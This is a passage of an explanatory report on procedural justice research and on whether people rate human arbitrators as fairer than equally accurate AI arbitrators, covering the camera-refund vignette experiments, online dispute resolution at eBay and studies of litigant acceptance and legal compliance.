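# Human and AI arbitrators: which people prefer, and how procedural justice shapes acceptance of decisions

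## What is an AI arbitrator, and what is procedural justice?

An AI arbitrator is software that decides a dispute between two parties or drafts the decision for a human to approve. Many people would rather have a human decide, even when researchers tell them the software is just as accurate. The main idea in the experiments behind that finding comes from older social psychology research on procedural justice. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process used to reach a decision, as distinct from the decision itself.

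A small dispute, written for the experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), introduces both ideas. John Smith buys a $2,500 camera from an online shop that promises refunds for goods that arrive damaged. The camera arrives with what he takes to be a small smudge on the lens, which he can't remove with a lens cloth. He emails a photo of the lens, and customer service replies that the camera does not appear to be damaged. He then sends pictures taken with the camera and says the mark is discolouring them, but the shop disagrees and refuses a refund. John wants to take legal action, but the terms of purchase require every dispute to go to arbitration.

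By this point both sides accept that a permanent smudge which discolours photographs would count as damage. They disagree only on the facts of whether there is a smudge and whether the photographs are discoloured. John loses, and some readers of the story learn that a human arbitrator ruled against him, while others learn that an algorithm did.

### Arbitration, mediation and court judgment

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, runs an arbitration centre and defines arbitration as a procedure in which the parties agree to submit their dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision, called an award. The procedure is private, and a party cannot withdraw on its own. If the loser ignores the award, the winner can ask a national court to enforce it. More than 165 states have signed a convention that lets courts set aside international awards only on very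 narrow grounds.

Mediation also involves a neutral outsider, but WIPO's *Guide to Arbitration* describes it as a continuation of the parties' own negotiation with someone to help. The mediator does not decide the dispute, so John could refuse every proposal and leave. A judge's decision binds both sides, but the judge's power comes from the state and does not depend on the parties' consent.

In a talk to American officials, Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, sorted procedures such as mediation and arbitration by how much control the parties have over the process and over the outcome (Rule, 2010, *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*). In mediation, a party has both, because there is no settlement without their agreement. In arbitration, they give up control of the outcome and keep, at best, some control of the process, by choosing what evidence to send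 and what to argue. Much of the research on procedural justice is about how much people value this control over the process.

John's case differs from textbook arbitration, in which two parties choose to arbitrate and then choose their arbitrator. John "agreed" only by buying a camera. Someone in his position may resent the procedure before the arbitrator decides anything, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the arbitrator is a machine.

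Textbook definitions also describe the arbitrator as a person. In one that the legal scholars Lew, Mistelis and Kröll collect, the parties refer their dispute to "an impartial third person", and another mentions a person or persons other than a court. The report later discusses whether software can legally fill that role and the services that now offer AI arbitration.

### How much of the work the software does

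"AI in arbitration" can refer to anything from a transcription tool to software that decides the claim. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, surveys this range. In its clerical role, software manages the case file, translates documents and transcribes hearings. In a larger role, it summarises the evidence, searches for relevant past decisions and drafts text. It can also predict or recommend an outcome, sometimes to the parties and sometimes to the arbitrator. In the two largest roles, it drafts the whole award for a human to approve or decides the case alone.

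Only the last two count here as AI arbitrators, and the drafted award is harder to classify. It is a hybrid procedure, in which human and machine share the decision, sometimes very unequally. An arbitrator might go back to John's photographs and rewrite the draft, or might approve it in ten seconds as the fortieth that morning. John would get the same signed document either way. The camera story is clearer because the algorithm decides by itself.

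The kind of machine people have in mind also matters. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, run in September 2020, John cannot converse with the algorithm. In the versions where he gets a hearing, a computer transcribes what he says for the algorithm to consider. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy point out that much of the research on attitudes to AI in law predates advanced language models, and that researchers often described the AI to participants only vaguely. People might react differently to a system that asks John a follow-up question about the smudge.

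### From eBay to the "fourth party"

Online dispute resolution, the settling of disputes through a digital platform with or without a human third party, began in the mid-1990s with online shopping. Strangers in different countries were having disputes over small sums, and it was impractical to take a $50 complaint to court.

In March 1999 eBay put a link on its site to a pilot run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts. About 200 disputes came in over two weeks, as Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, which was then the most anyone had handled online. The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million eBay disputes. eBay brought the work in-house in 2003 and hired Rule to build the system. The volume eventually passed 60 million disputes a year, averaging about $100 each, according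 to Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*. A thousand skilled mediators could not have handled that many disputes, and nobody will pay a $50 fee to settle a $50 dispute.

So the team built a process with several stages. Software first helped the complainant work out what had gone wrong, then helped the buyer and seller negotiate directly. If they still disagreed, eBay or its payment company, PayPal, decided the case. Some processes had no human third party. When a buyer failed to pay, the seller reported it, the buyer had seven days to respond, and the seller could end the exchange by giving the buyer a "strike". eBay suspended buyers who received too many strikes in too short a time. Buyers could appeal, but the system granted every first appeal automatically, without telling them so. A person looked only at second appeals, which numbered a few thousand a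 year out of millions of cases. *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*, a trade-press report by PYMNTS, stated that 90% of all eBay disputes involved no human intervention.

Rule credits the approach to Katsh and Janet Rifkin's 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*, in which they called the technology the "fourth party". The two disputants are the first and second parties, the human mediator or arbitrator is the third, and the software is the fourth, with a role of its own. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy note that the software can support the human third party or replace them. Researchers on an EU-funded project described in the CORDIS database now write of the "vanishing third party".

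eBay's system was an ancestor of AI arbitration and not quite an instance of it. The company was enforcing order in its own marketplace, and by Rule's account users rarely saw it as impartial. But one of its design choices leads straight to the psychology. Rule's team gave buyers no free text box for their opening complaint. Buyers ticked options on a form and the software composed a civil first message for them, because an angry opening tended to sour the whole exchange. That may well have produced more settlements. It also meant that a buyer with a grievance could not begin by telling the story in their own words.

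### Fair, favourable and legitimate

Psychologists use the term *voice* for the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker before the decision. Voice has been central to the study of procedural justice since John Thibaut and Laurens Walker began that work in the 1970s. They argued that disputants see a procedure as fair when they can state their concerns in an effort to influence the result. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal added other criteria, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and a way to correct mistakes. A machine might do well on several of these, which is one reason to doubt that procedural justice must favour humans.

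People often confuse procedural justice with three other concepts. *Outcome favourability* is how much a person gains or loses from a decision. For John, $2,500 is at stake. *Distributive justice* is the fairness of the outcome itself, which Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, ties to whether the decision follows the appropriate rule for dividing things up. Both sides in John's case have already agreed on the rule, so if the lens is in fact clean, the refusal is just but still unfavourable to him.

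Suppose the smudge is real, and the arbitrator grants the refund without looking at any of the photographs. John gets a favourable and just outcome from a bad procedure. If the arbitrator instead examines the lens, hears John out and explains the reasoning, but reaches the wrong decision, the outcome is unjust even though the procedure was good. Studies of procedural justice mostly examine how people respond to decisions in this second kind of case. They have found that people accept an outcome more readily when they think the procedure was fair, which is called the *fair process effect*. The next section discusses why this happens.

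*Legitimacy* is broader because it concerns the decision-maker rather than a single case. It is the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that people ought to obey. John could think the arbitrator was careful and polite but still deny that a body named in the shop's small print has any right to rule on his camera. He could also respect the institution but think it handled his case badly. This distinction seems especially important for AI, since someone may accept that an algorithm weighed the evidence properly but object that it had no right to judge them at all.

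Colquitt reports that hundreds of studies have found judgments of fairness to be distinct from the favourability of the outcome. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that researchers cannot study the two in isolation, because the effect of a fair procedure depends on how good the outcome was, and vice versa. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 German students that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their course topics, although the process was identical. The supposed decision-maker made no difference to how fair the students found the process, but their fairness ratings were strongly associated with how much they liked their topic. This was a low-stakes allocation with no opponent, so it is weak evidence about disputes, but it shows why a study can produce misleading results if it doesn't account for differences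 in favourability. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by making John lose in every version, so their study provides no evidence about winners.

In these studies, procedural justice means how fair people perceive a procedure to be, so they can find a rigged procedure fair or distrust a sound one.

### Rating, choosing and complying

The camera story comes from a *vignette experiment*, in which people read randomly varied versions of a short story and rate it. Chen and colleagues varied four things: whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, whether the decision was *interpretable* (John could follow how the decision-maker had reached it and see what would have changed it), and whether the case concerned the camera, bail or a prison sentence. Each participant read one of the 24 resulting versions. Two of the three cases belong in a criminal court,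 which is typical of this literature, as even studies that include arbitration often focus mainly on other kinds of decisions.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Because the versions were assigned at random, the researchers can attribute a difference in average ratings to the change in the story if it is larger than chance would produce. The *human-AI fairness gap* is that difference when only the decision-maker changes. If the human arbitrator averaged 4.6 and the algorithm 4.1, the gap would be half a point. That might mean that half of readers would rate the algorithm one point lower than the human, or that one in twelve would rate it 1 instead of 7 and the rest would rate both the same, and the averages alone don't show which.

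The story presents both decision-makers as highly competent, but readers may not believe it, so Chen and colleagues also asked how often, from 0 to 100, the decision-maker would be correct. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human's judgment even when the algorithm does as well or better, so a reader who prefers the human because they think the algorithm makes more mistakes is showing doubt about its accuracy rather than algorithm aversion. Researchers can use the answers about accuracy, voice and other beliefs to estimate how much of the gap between human and AI arbitrators each belief explains. This technique is called mediation analysis and is unrelated to mediation as a way of settling disputes.

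Ratings are easy to collect, but the people giving them don't gain or lose money from the decision. An *incentivised experiment* is more realistic because the decision changes what participants are paid. Researchers can also observe which decision-maker people choose. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), a laboratory study of decisions about redistributing money, found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm as the decision-maker. But participants rated the decisions made by humans more favourably, a difference that measuring only choices or only ratings would have missed.

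Compliance is the third thing to measure, and the hardest. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list separate lines of research linking judgments of procedural justice to which procedures people prefer, how satisfied they are afterwards, whether they accept authority and whether they obey the law. A link to one of these does not guarantee a link to the next. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) likewise separates feeling obliged to obey from actually obeying. The closest study to a direct test in arbitration is *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993), which examined whether real litigants accepted the awards in court-ordered arbitration. In American programmes of that kind, a party who dislikes the award can usually demand a trial, so accepting it is a choice with financial consequences.

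Ordinary binding arbitration offers no such exit, so people's obedience to a decision may reveal little about what they think of it. John might rate a human arbitrator as fairer but choose the algorithm because it is free and would decide by tomorrow. If he lost, he might drop the matter whether a human or the algorithm had ruled against him, because a lawyer would cost more than the camera.

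## Why do people accept decisions that go against them?

Research on procedural justice is mostly about people who, unlike John, could realistically appeal, demand a trial or ignore an order, but go along with the decision anyway. Nearly all of it concerns human decision-makers, and most of it predates software that could plausibly decide a dispute.

### Control over the process and control over the decision

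John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer, began by asking which kind of trial people find fairer. *Suppose It's Not True* (Hensler, 2002) describes one of their early experiments, in which students played defendants in a simulated criminal case. Some had an adversarial hearing, in which they chose an attorney (played by a law student) who presented evidence on their behalf to a "judge". Others had an inquisitorial hearing, in which a single assigned attorney presented the evidence for both sides. Students who had the adversarial hearing were more satisfied and thought it was fairer, whether the judge found them guilty or innocent.

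Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing control over the process (*process control*) from control over the outcome (*decision control*), a distinction Rule later used to sort procedures. A defendant has no decision control in either kind of trial, but has much more process control in the adversarial one.

They and their colleagues then moved on to civil disputes and compared five procedures that combined the two kinds of control differently.

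| Researchers' name | Who presents the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties, to each other | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties | The parties, after hearing a third party's opinion |
| Moot | The parties | The parties and the third party, who must all agree |
| Arbitration | The parties | The third party |
| Autocratic decision | The third party gathers it | The third party |

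The students read descriptions of the procedures without these names, so the label "mediation" could not mislead them. Hensler points out that this procedure was really non-binding arbitration, because the third party listened and gave an opinion but did nothing to help the parties bargain. Students preferred the procedures in which the parties presented the evidence. Among those, they preferred to have a neutral outsider make the decision, so they thought arbitration was the fairest. Thibaut and Walker reasoned that controlling the evidence gave people the best chance to make their case, and that a neutral decision-maker offered the best chance of a result that reflected the evidence and ended the dispute.

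Students found the adversarial format fairer, but in another of the team's experiments it gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the available facts than the inquisitorial format did. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) summarises this experiment.

Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson objected in 1979 that the experiments left out the context of real disputes and artificially limited people's choices. They also suspected that American students were merely endorsing the American system. Later studies weakened this cultural objection by finding the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. But in a study by Kwok Leung that Hensler cites, students in Hong Kong strongly preferred mediation for a dispute over a traffic accident, while Americans liked mediation and adversarial adjudication equally. Both groups still rated adjudication the fairest. Studies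 of real litigants addressed the complaint about artificial disputes.

### Why having a say matters

Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it gave them a better chance of a good result. This is the *instrumental* explanation.

In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a *relational* explanation, which they called the group-value model. People depend on groups that can help them but can also neglect or exploit them, so they look for signs of where they stand, including in how an authority handles their case. According to Lind and Tyler, people pay particular attention to whether the procedure is neutral, whether they can trust the decision-maker's motives, and whether the decision-maker treats them with the politeness and respect due to a full member of the group. An arbitrator who listens to John for ten minutes shows him that his account deserves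 attention, even if he then loses.

Both explanations predict that people will want to speak in most situations, but their predictions differ when speaking cannot change the result. An invitation to speak after the decision should still make the procedure seem fairer if voice also conveys respect, but it should have no value to people, and might even insult them, if they value voice only as a way to influence the decision.

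In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how having a say affects whether people see a procedure as fair. About 180 undergraduates worked on a task for which the experimenter set a performance goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, but still higher than those who never spoke.

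Instrumental motives can't easily explain why speaking too late to affect the decision helped more than not speaking at all. Thibaut and Walker would expect the further benefit of speaking in time, but respect could also explain it, since asking for someone's opinion before deciding is more respectful than asking afterwards. Students' sense of control accounted for some but not all of the benefit of voice, so both explanations seem partly right. The experiment was about a work target, with no opponent and little to lose, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain in a dispute over $2,500.

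Other studies support the relational explanation by showing that procedure matters more when people care about the group. MacCoun describes a survey of union members who had been in conflict with their supervisors. Those who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, but this did not hold for members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. In studies of workplace conflicts in the United States and Japan, fair treatment mattered more when both sides belonged to the same group, and a favourable outcome mattered more when they didn't. It is unclear what group a buyer shares with an arbitrator imposed by the shop's terms of purchase, or whether software can confer standing on anyone. However, Chen and colleagues found that a hearing raised fairness ratings even when the decision-maker was an algorithm.

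Lind later developed a third account, *fairness heuristic theory*, with Kees van den Bos. People who hand a decision to someone else rarely know whether they can trust that person, and often can't tell whether the result is fair because they don't know what others in their position received. So they judge by what they can see, which is usually the procedure. If this is right, voice should matter less when people have better information, and in laboratory experiments it did. The effect of voice shrank, though it rarely disappeared, when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what other people had received, or learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. MacCoun doubts that these conditions are common outside the laboratory, and ordinary disputants seldom know what their arbitrator awarded in earlier cases.

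### What litigants thought of arbitration

In the 1980s New Jersey began sending smaller car-accident claims to arbitration before trial. The hearings were short and informal, and either side could reject the award and go to court. MacCoun, who led the evaluation, reports that far more cases ended in a hearing and that cases took longer to finish, although officials had expected the programme to save time. Few cases had gone to trial before, so arbitration mostly replaced private settlement, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. When the researchers asked litigants why they had chosen a hearing, the most popular reason was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning and saving money.

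*Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989) reports a larger comparison, based on interviews with 286 people involved in fairly small personal injury cases in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. If the parties couldn't settle, one of the three courts held a trial, another required non-binding arbitration first, and the third required a settlement conference with a judge. The arbitration hearings were brief. Three arbitrators sat in a small jury room and later sent a written decision without findings of fact or legal rulings.

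Litigants nevertheless saw these hearings, like trials, as fairer than a settlement negotiated between the two sides. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990), the journal article on the same interviews, attributes this to litigants' impression that their case was treated with more respect in trials and arbitration. Fairness ratings and satisfaction had little to do with how much money people had won or lost, what the case had cost or how long it had taken. The best predictors of perceived fairness were whether litigants felt they had some control over the process, whether it seemed careful, thorough and unbiased, and whether they were treated with dignity.

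Litigants in the study liked arbitration because it was dignified and careful, not because it was informal. Privacy did not affect how fair they thought a procedure was, although it is one of arbitration's main selling points. Hensler, who worked on the study, adds that defendants were particularly pleased to vindicate themselves publicly at trial, even when they lost.

Litigants rated judges' settlement conferences worst. Their lawyers met with the judge in chambers while they sat outside, wondering what was going on. They judged the procedure without having seen it, and Hensler notes that some distrusted their own lawyers' accounts of it.

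This last finding may explain an apparent conflict with later research. Shestowsky surveyed litigants in Utah, California and Oregon courts after their cases ended. According to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, those who had attended a mediation or negotiation rated the procedure as fairer than did those who had attended a trial or arbitration. Litigants who had not attended saw the two kinds of procedure as about equally fair. In the 1990 study, lawyers usually reached settlements away from the litigants, so part of the advantage that trials and arbitration had may have come from letting litigants attend.

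The almost 500 litigants surveyed in Shestowsky's *The Psychology of Procedural Preference* (2014) also rated the procedures before using any of them. They found arbitration, binding or not, less attractive than mediation, a trial before a judge, or negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. This is nearly the opposite of what Thibaut and Walker's students said. It shows that people can dislike the idea of a procedure that others rate highly after going through it.

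Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) argue that people choosing a procedure in advance think mainly about which one will get them the best result, because they believe that they and everyone else act out of self-interest. Afterwards, they argue, people judge the procedure by how it treated them. MacCoun is less sure that the later judgment is the truer one, since people who are stuck with a result may talk themselves into thinking well of the procedure that produced it.

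### Who accepted the award

Litigants' decisions to accept or reject an award are better evidence than stated opinions. In New Jersey, litigants who thought their hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. The 1993 study by Lind and colleagues examined the same choice in federal courts, where companies and individuals suing over injuries and contracts had to go to arbitration first.

The main result MacCoun reports is that litigants' acceptance of an award was more strongly linked to judging the procedure fair than to the size of the award. The standardised path coefficients were .47 for perceived fairness and .20 for award size. Each coefficient estimates how many standard deviations acceptance changes when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays fixed. Litigants' opinion of the award was also a weaker predictor than their opinion of the procedure.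 Much or all of the award's effect on acceptance seemed to run through perceived fairness, so that a bad award made the procedure look worse, and litigants who thought the procedure was bad rejected the award. Corporate litigants also relied heavily on fairness, which counts against the view that procedural justice is just a comfort for inexperienced individuals.

The study still has two weaknesses. It did not randomly assign litigants to fair or unfair hearings, so someone already inclined to settle may have both accepted the award and thought better of the arbitrator. The comparison between .47 and .20 is also hard to interpret. MacCoun warns against comparing predictors this way, since measurement error and a narrow range of cases can shrink either number. And an award of $20,000 may be a good or a bad result, depending on what the claim was worth.

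The arbitrator's own conduct seems to matter a great deal. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied people who had taken grievances to mediation or arbitration, and found that how the third party carried out the procedure was a key influence on whether they thought it was fair. Instrumental considerations helped to explain the judgments only of those who lost. Hensler, discussing labour arbitration in *Judging arbitration*, likewise concluded that people who have to arbitrate will look for involvement, an unbiased arbitrator who considers the evidence, and dignified treatment. The union perspective presented alongside hers put more weight on the outcome, the remedy and access to the other side's documents; unions arbitrate repeatedly, so they have good reason to track their results.

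### Procedure matters most to losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe how, across 45 studies, a fair procedure typically made more difference when the outcome was bad. Getting a good outcome also mattered more when the procedure was unfair.

These two statements describe the same pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose winners rate an arbitrator 6 out of 7 after a fair hearing and 5.5 after an unfair one, while losers give 4.5 and 2.5. A fair hearing raises winners' ratings by half a point and losers' ratings by two points. Winning raises ratings by 1.5 points after a fair hearing and by 3 after an unfair one. People are very unhappy only when they both lose and think the procedure was unfair.

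Fairness heuristic theory offers a plausible explanation for this. Winners have little reason to wonder about the arbitrator's motives, but losers want to know whether the arbitrator was biased, lazy or simply unpersuaded, and the procedure gives them the best clues. The pattern also matters for interpreting experiments in which everyone loses, such as the camera story, because reactions to procedure are likely to be strongest there.

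Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. John might still think the refusal was wrong but have a decent opinion of the arbitrator.

Fair procedure can have less effect when people feel sure they know the right answer. In a study MacCoun describes, Linda Skitka and a colleague gave participants a story about a criminal trial. When the defendant's guilt was unclear, the fairness of the trial affected what participants thought of the verdict. But when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however good the trial had been. John can see the smudge on the lens he is holding, so a careful hearing may do little to help him accept a decision against him. Yet many litigants are just as certain that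 they are right, and the studies of real courts found that they still responded to procedure. MacCoun regards the limits of procedure's effect as unsettled.

### From accepting a decision to obeying the law

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler extended these ideas from single disputes to the law in general. He argued that people obey the law because they regard the authorities as legitimate, and not only because they fear punishment, which is the usual explanation. In his view, people regard the authorities as legitimate largely because the authorities seem to act fairly.

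The evidence came from a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. Tyler's team telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and reached 804 of them again about a year later. They asked about experiences with the police and courts, and how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. Interviewing people twice helps researchers test whether opinions of the authorities influence behaviour or the other way round. MacCoun reports that earlier opinions predicted later behaviour better than earlier behaviour predicted later opinions, as we would expect if seeing the authorities as fair leads people to obey.

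Tyler found that perceived fairness affected obedience only indirectly. People who thought the police and judges acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law.

A later survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo suggests that accepting a decision is quite different from complying with it. Willing acceptance depended more on trust in the authority's motives (coefficient .46) and fair treatment (.32) than on the fairness of the outcome (.09). For compliance, the coefficients were only .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo argue that force can make people comply with a decision but can't make them accept it willingly. Courts can enforce binding arbitration decisions, so a fair hearing might make losers much less resentful but only slightly more likely to pay.

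Procedural fairness has larger effects on behaviour when people have a free choice. MacCoun describes a study in which Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. Whether workers filed a lawsuit correlated most strongly with how their employers had treated them during the dismissal, more so than with how much money they expected to win.

### Does fairness cause compliance?

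Most of this evidence is correlational, and the political scientist James Gibson challenged Tyler's reading of it. In *Understandings of Justice* (1989), he used a 1987 national survey about the US Supreme Court. Interviewers asked people to name the political group they disliked most and to imagine that it wanted to hold a demonstration in their neighbourhood. About 14% said they would probably try to stop it, even if that meant breaking the law. This fell to 12% when respondents were asked to imagine that the Supreme Court had ruled in the group's favour. People who regarded the Court as legitimate were more likely to accept the ruling, but believing its procedures were fair made no difference.

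Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, reanalysed the answers of about 600 of these people. They argued that Gibson had looked only for a direct effect of fairness on acceptance, by putting fairness and legitimacy into the same equation as rival causes. If fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, holding legitimacy constant hides that effect. Fairness correlated with legitimacy at .42, and legitimacy correlated with acceptance at .15. If fairness works only through legitimacy, its correlation with acceptance should be about .42 × .15, or .06, which is close to the actual figure of .05.

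Gibson replied in *Institutional Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, and Compliance with Supreme Court Decisions* that respect for an institution might lead people to see its procedures as fair, rather than the other way around. Most Americans don't know how the Supreme Court reaches its decisions. They probably form a general opinion of it from their upbringing and political values, then assume its procedures are fair if they respect it.

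The multiplication can't show the direction of causation, because the predicted correlation between fairness and acceptance is still .42 × .15, or about .06, if legitimacy causes people both to think the procedures are fair and to accept the rulings. Even if Tyler and Rasinski are right about the direction, a correlation that small accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in acceptance.

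Jeffery Mondak observed in *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* that neither side had conclusive evidence, and he tried to settle the question with an experiment. Telling people that the Court was scrupulous about its procedures did not change how legitimate they thought it was. MacCoun finds this unpersuasive because Mondak could change only what people heard about the Court, not how it behaved. MacCoun thinks fairness and legitimacy almost certainly influence each other.

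Litigants know something about the procedure in their own case, and Gibson accepted that their opinion of it may affect their satisfaction and perhaps their compliance. Gibson's criticism therefore applies less to studies of arbitration than to studies of remote courts. But it may also apply to research on AI arbitrators. Someone who reads a paragraph about an algorithm they have never used is more like Gibson's survey respondents than Lind's litigants, and may fill in the details from a general opinion of AI.

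Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised a broader objection in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), a review that dealt mainly with policing. Tyler's theory is useful only if better treatment by officers changes what people think of the police, and this makes them more law-abiding. Nagin and Telep found plenty of evidence that people who think the police are fair break fewer laws, but very little evidence that either step is causal. For example, people who grow up in safe neighbourhoods may have better experiences with the police and also be less likely to offend, without one causing the other.

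Field experiments have produced mixed results even on whether fair treatment improves people's opinion of the police. In Queensland, Australia, police followed a script designed to be fair and respectful at randomly chosen roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers' opinions got slightly worse. Both experiments relied on questionnaires and did not track later offending.

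In an article subtitled *A Rush to Judgment?*, published in the same journal volume, Tyler replied that Nagin and Telep had been too quick to discount a large body of consistent non-experimental research. A 2019 meta-analysis by Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger pooled dozens of studies and found that perceived fairness was correlated with legitimacy, and legitimacy with compliance, which fits Tyler's account. Pooling makes the estimates of these correlations more precise, but it doesn't show that fairness causes legitimacy or that legitimacy causes compliance.

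Stronger evidence came in 2022, when David Weisburd and colleagues published a randomised trial of procedural justice training for police in three American cities. Recorded crime fell by about 14% at the high-crime locations that trained officers patrolled, compared with those that other officers patrolled. But residents of those areas did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, so the training may have worked in a different way from the one Tyler proposed.

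For disputes, the best causal evidence still comes from simulations. MacCoun cites experiments in which a fairer procedure made people more willing to comply with tax rules, and others on how mental health professionals react to malpractice verdicts. Participants in these experiments only said what they would do. The arbitration studies measured litigants' actual behavior, but without random assignment.

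## Do people rate a human decision-maker as fairer than an equally accurate AI?

On average, people rate the human as fairer. In two large experiments, Chen and colleagues described both a human and an algorithm as highly accurate, and readers still rated the algorithm's procedure about half a point less fair on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because some readers expected the algorithm to make more mistakes despite the description. Most of the gap probably has other causes, but that conclusion depends on a statistical analysis whose assumptions nobody can check.

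Unlike the courthouse studies of arbitration, these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, but the participants were reading about somebody else's case.

### Three cases that John loses

For the first experiment, in September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 Americans through Lucid Theorem, a service that fills quotas for age, gender, race and politics so that a sample resembles the national population. Each participant read about John Smith in one of three scenarios. In the first, he wants a $2,500 refund for the camera. In the second, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family lives on his earnings. In the third, he has robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack, and he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years. Depending on the scenario, he is denied the refund,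 denied bail or sentenced to the full fifteen years.

Depending on the case, the decision-maker has to look at a lens, predict whether John will flee or reoffend, or judge how much he is to blame. The researchers thought it plausible that readers would mind an algorithm less when it examined photographs than when it decided a prison sentence.

In the bail story, readers learned either that the judges were "very experienced" or that the algorithm used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". Both groups read that the decision-maker could predict the two risks "to a very high degree of accuracy". This equates the two only loosely, because the judges are described by their experience and the algorithm by its method, and a sceptical reader has no error rates to compare.

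Readers learned that a hearing let the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, assess John's credibility and emotions. If John had no hearing, the story described what he was missing, which may have made the lack of a hearing more annoying than it would be to a litigant who never expected one.

In the interpretable versions, the decision-maker followed a flowchart anyone could retrace. In the others, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to explain simply. Interpretability in this sense is different from giving reasons, because a language model could write three pages on why it refused John's refund without anyone being able to trace how it reached that decision.

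Across all three cases, readers rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points lower than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and an interpretable decision by 0.305. More than a fifth of readers later misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the effect of a hearing may be somewhat larger among people who noticed it.

The 0.466-point gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, since the standard errors in the article imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly two points. Ratings from readers of the same story varied far more than the average ratings of the human and algorithm versions differed. The gap is real, but knowing only that a person had read about an algorithm would not help much in guessing their rating.

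### Arbitration came last

The averages for each case follow from the regression that Chen and colleagues report.

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund (arbitration) | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Prison sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap widens as the stakes rise and the decision depends more on moral judgment, as the researchers had thought plausible, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. The researchers correctly conclude that they found no evidence that the human advantage grows with the stakes, but they also found no good evidence that it doesn't. The sentencing gap is 0.20 points larger than the arbitration gap, with a standard error of 0.23, so the true sentencing gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 points smaller than the arbitration gap to 0.65 points larger.

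The arbitration gap is quite uncertain. Only about a third of the sample read the camera story, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to 0.7 points. The second experiment dropped the camera story, so this is the article's only estimate for arbitration.

Readers rated arbitration poorly with either decision-maker, which is the most striking result in the table. They thought the procedure was fairer when an algorithm sentenced John to fifteen years in prison than when a human arbitrator refused him a refund. The human arbitrator's 3.59 is below the middle of the scale, so readers on average leaned towards calling the procedure unfair. Ratings were at least a point higher in each of the other stories than in the camera story, a difference more than twice as large as the effect of replacing the human with an algorithm.

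Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see public courts as fairer than private arbitration, though they note that the study wasn't designed to test this. Other differences between the stories could explain the result. In the camera story, John never really chose arbitration. He also looks more like a victim there than in the bail story, where the police found the drugs in his car, or the sentencing story, where he has admitted the crime. Readers who were fairly sure he deserved his money may have blamed the procedure for the outcome. If AI arbitrators are introduced, consumers may rate the procedure poorly mostly because arbitration is compulsory, and using a human arbitrator instead wouldn't change that.

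A hearing seemed to raise ratings most in arbitration. It added 0.46 points in the camera story, averaged over human and algorithmic arbitrators, compared with 0.21 for bail and 0.29 for sentencing, though these differences could also be due to chance. Interpretability added 0.25 points in the camera story, which was not statistically significant.

### Can a hearing make up for the missing human?

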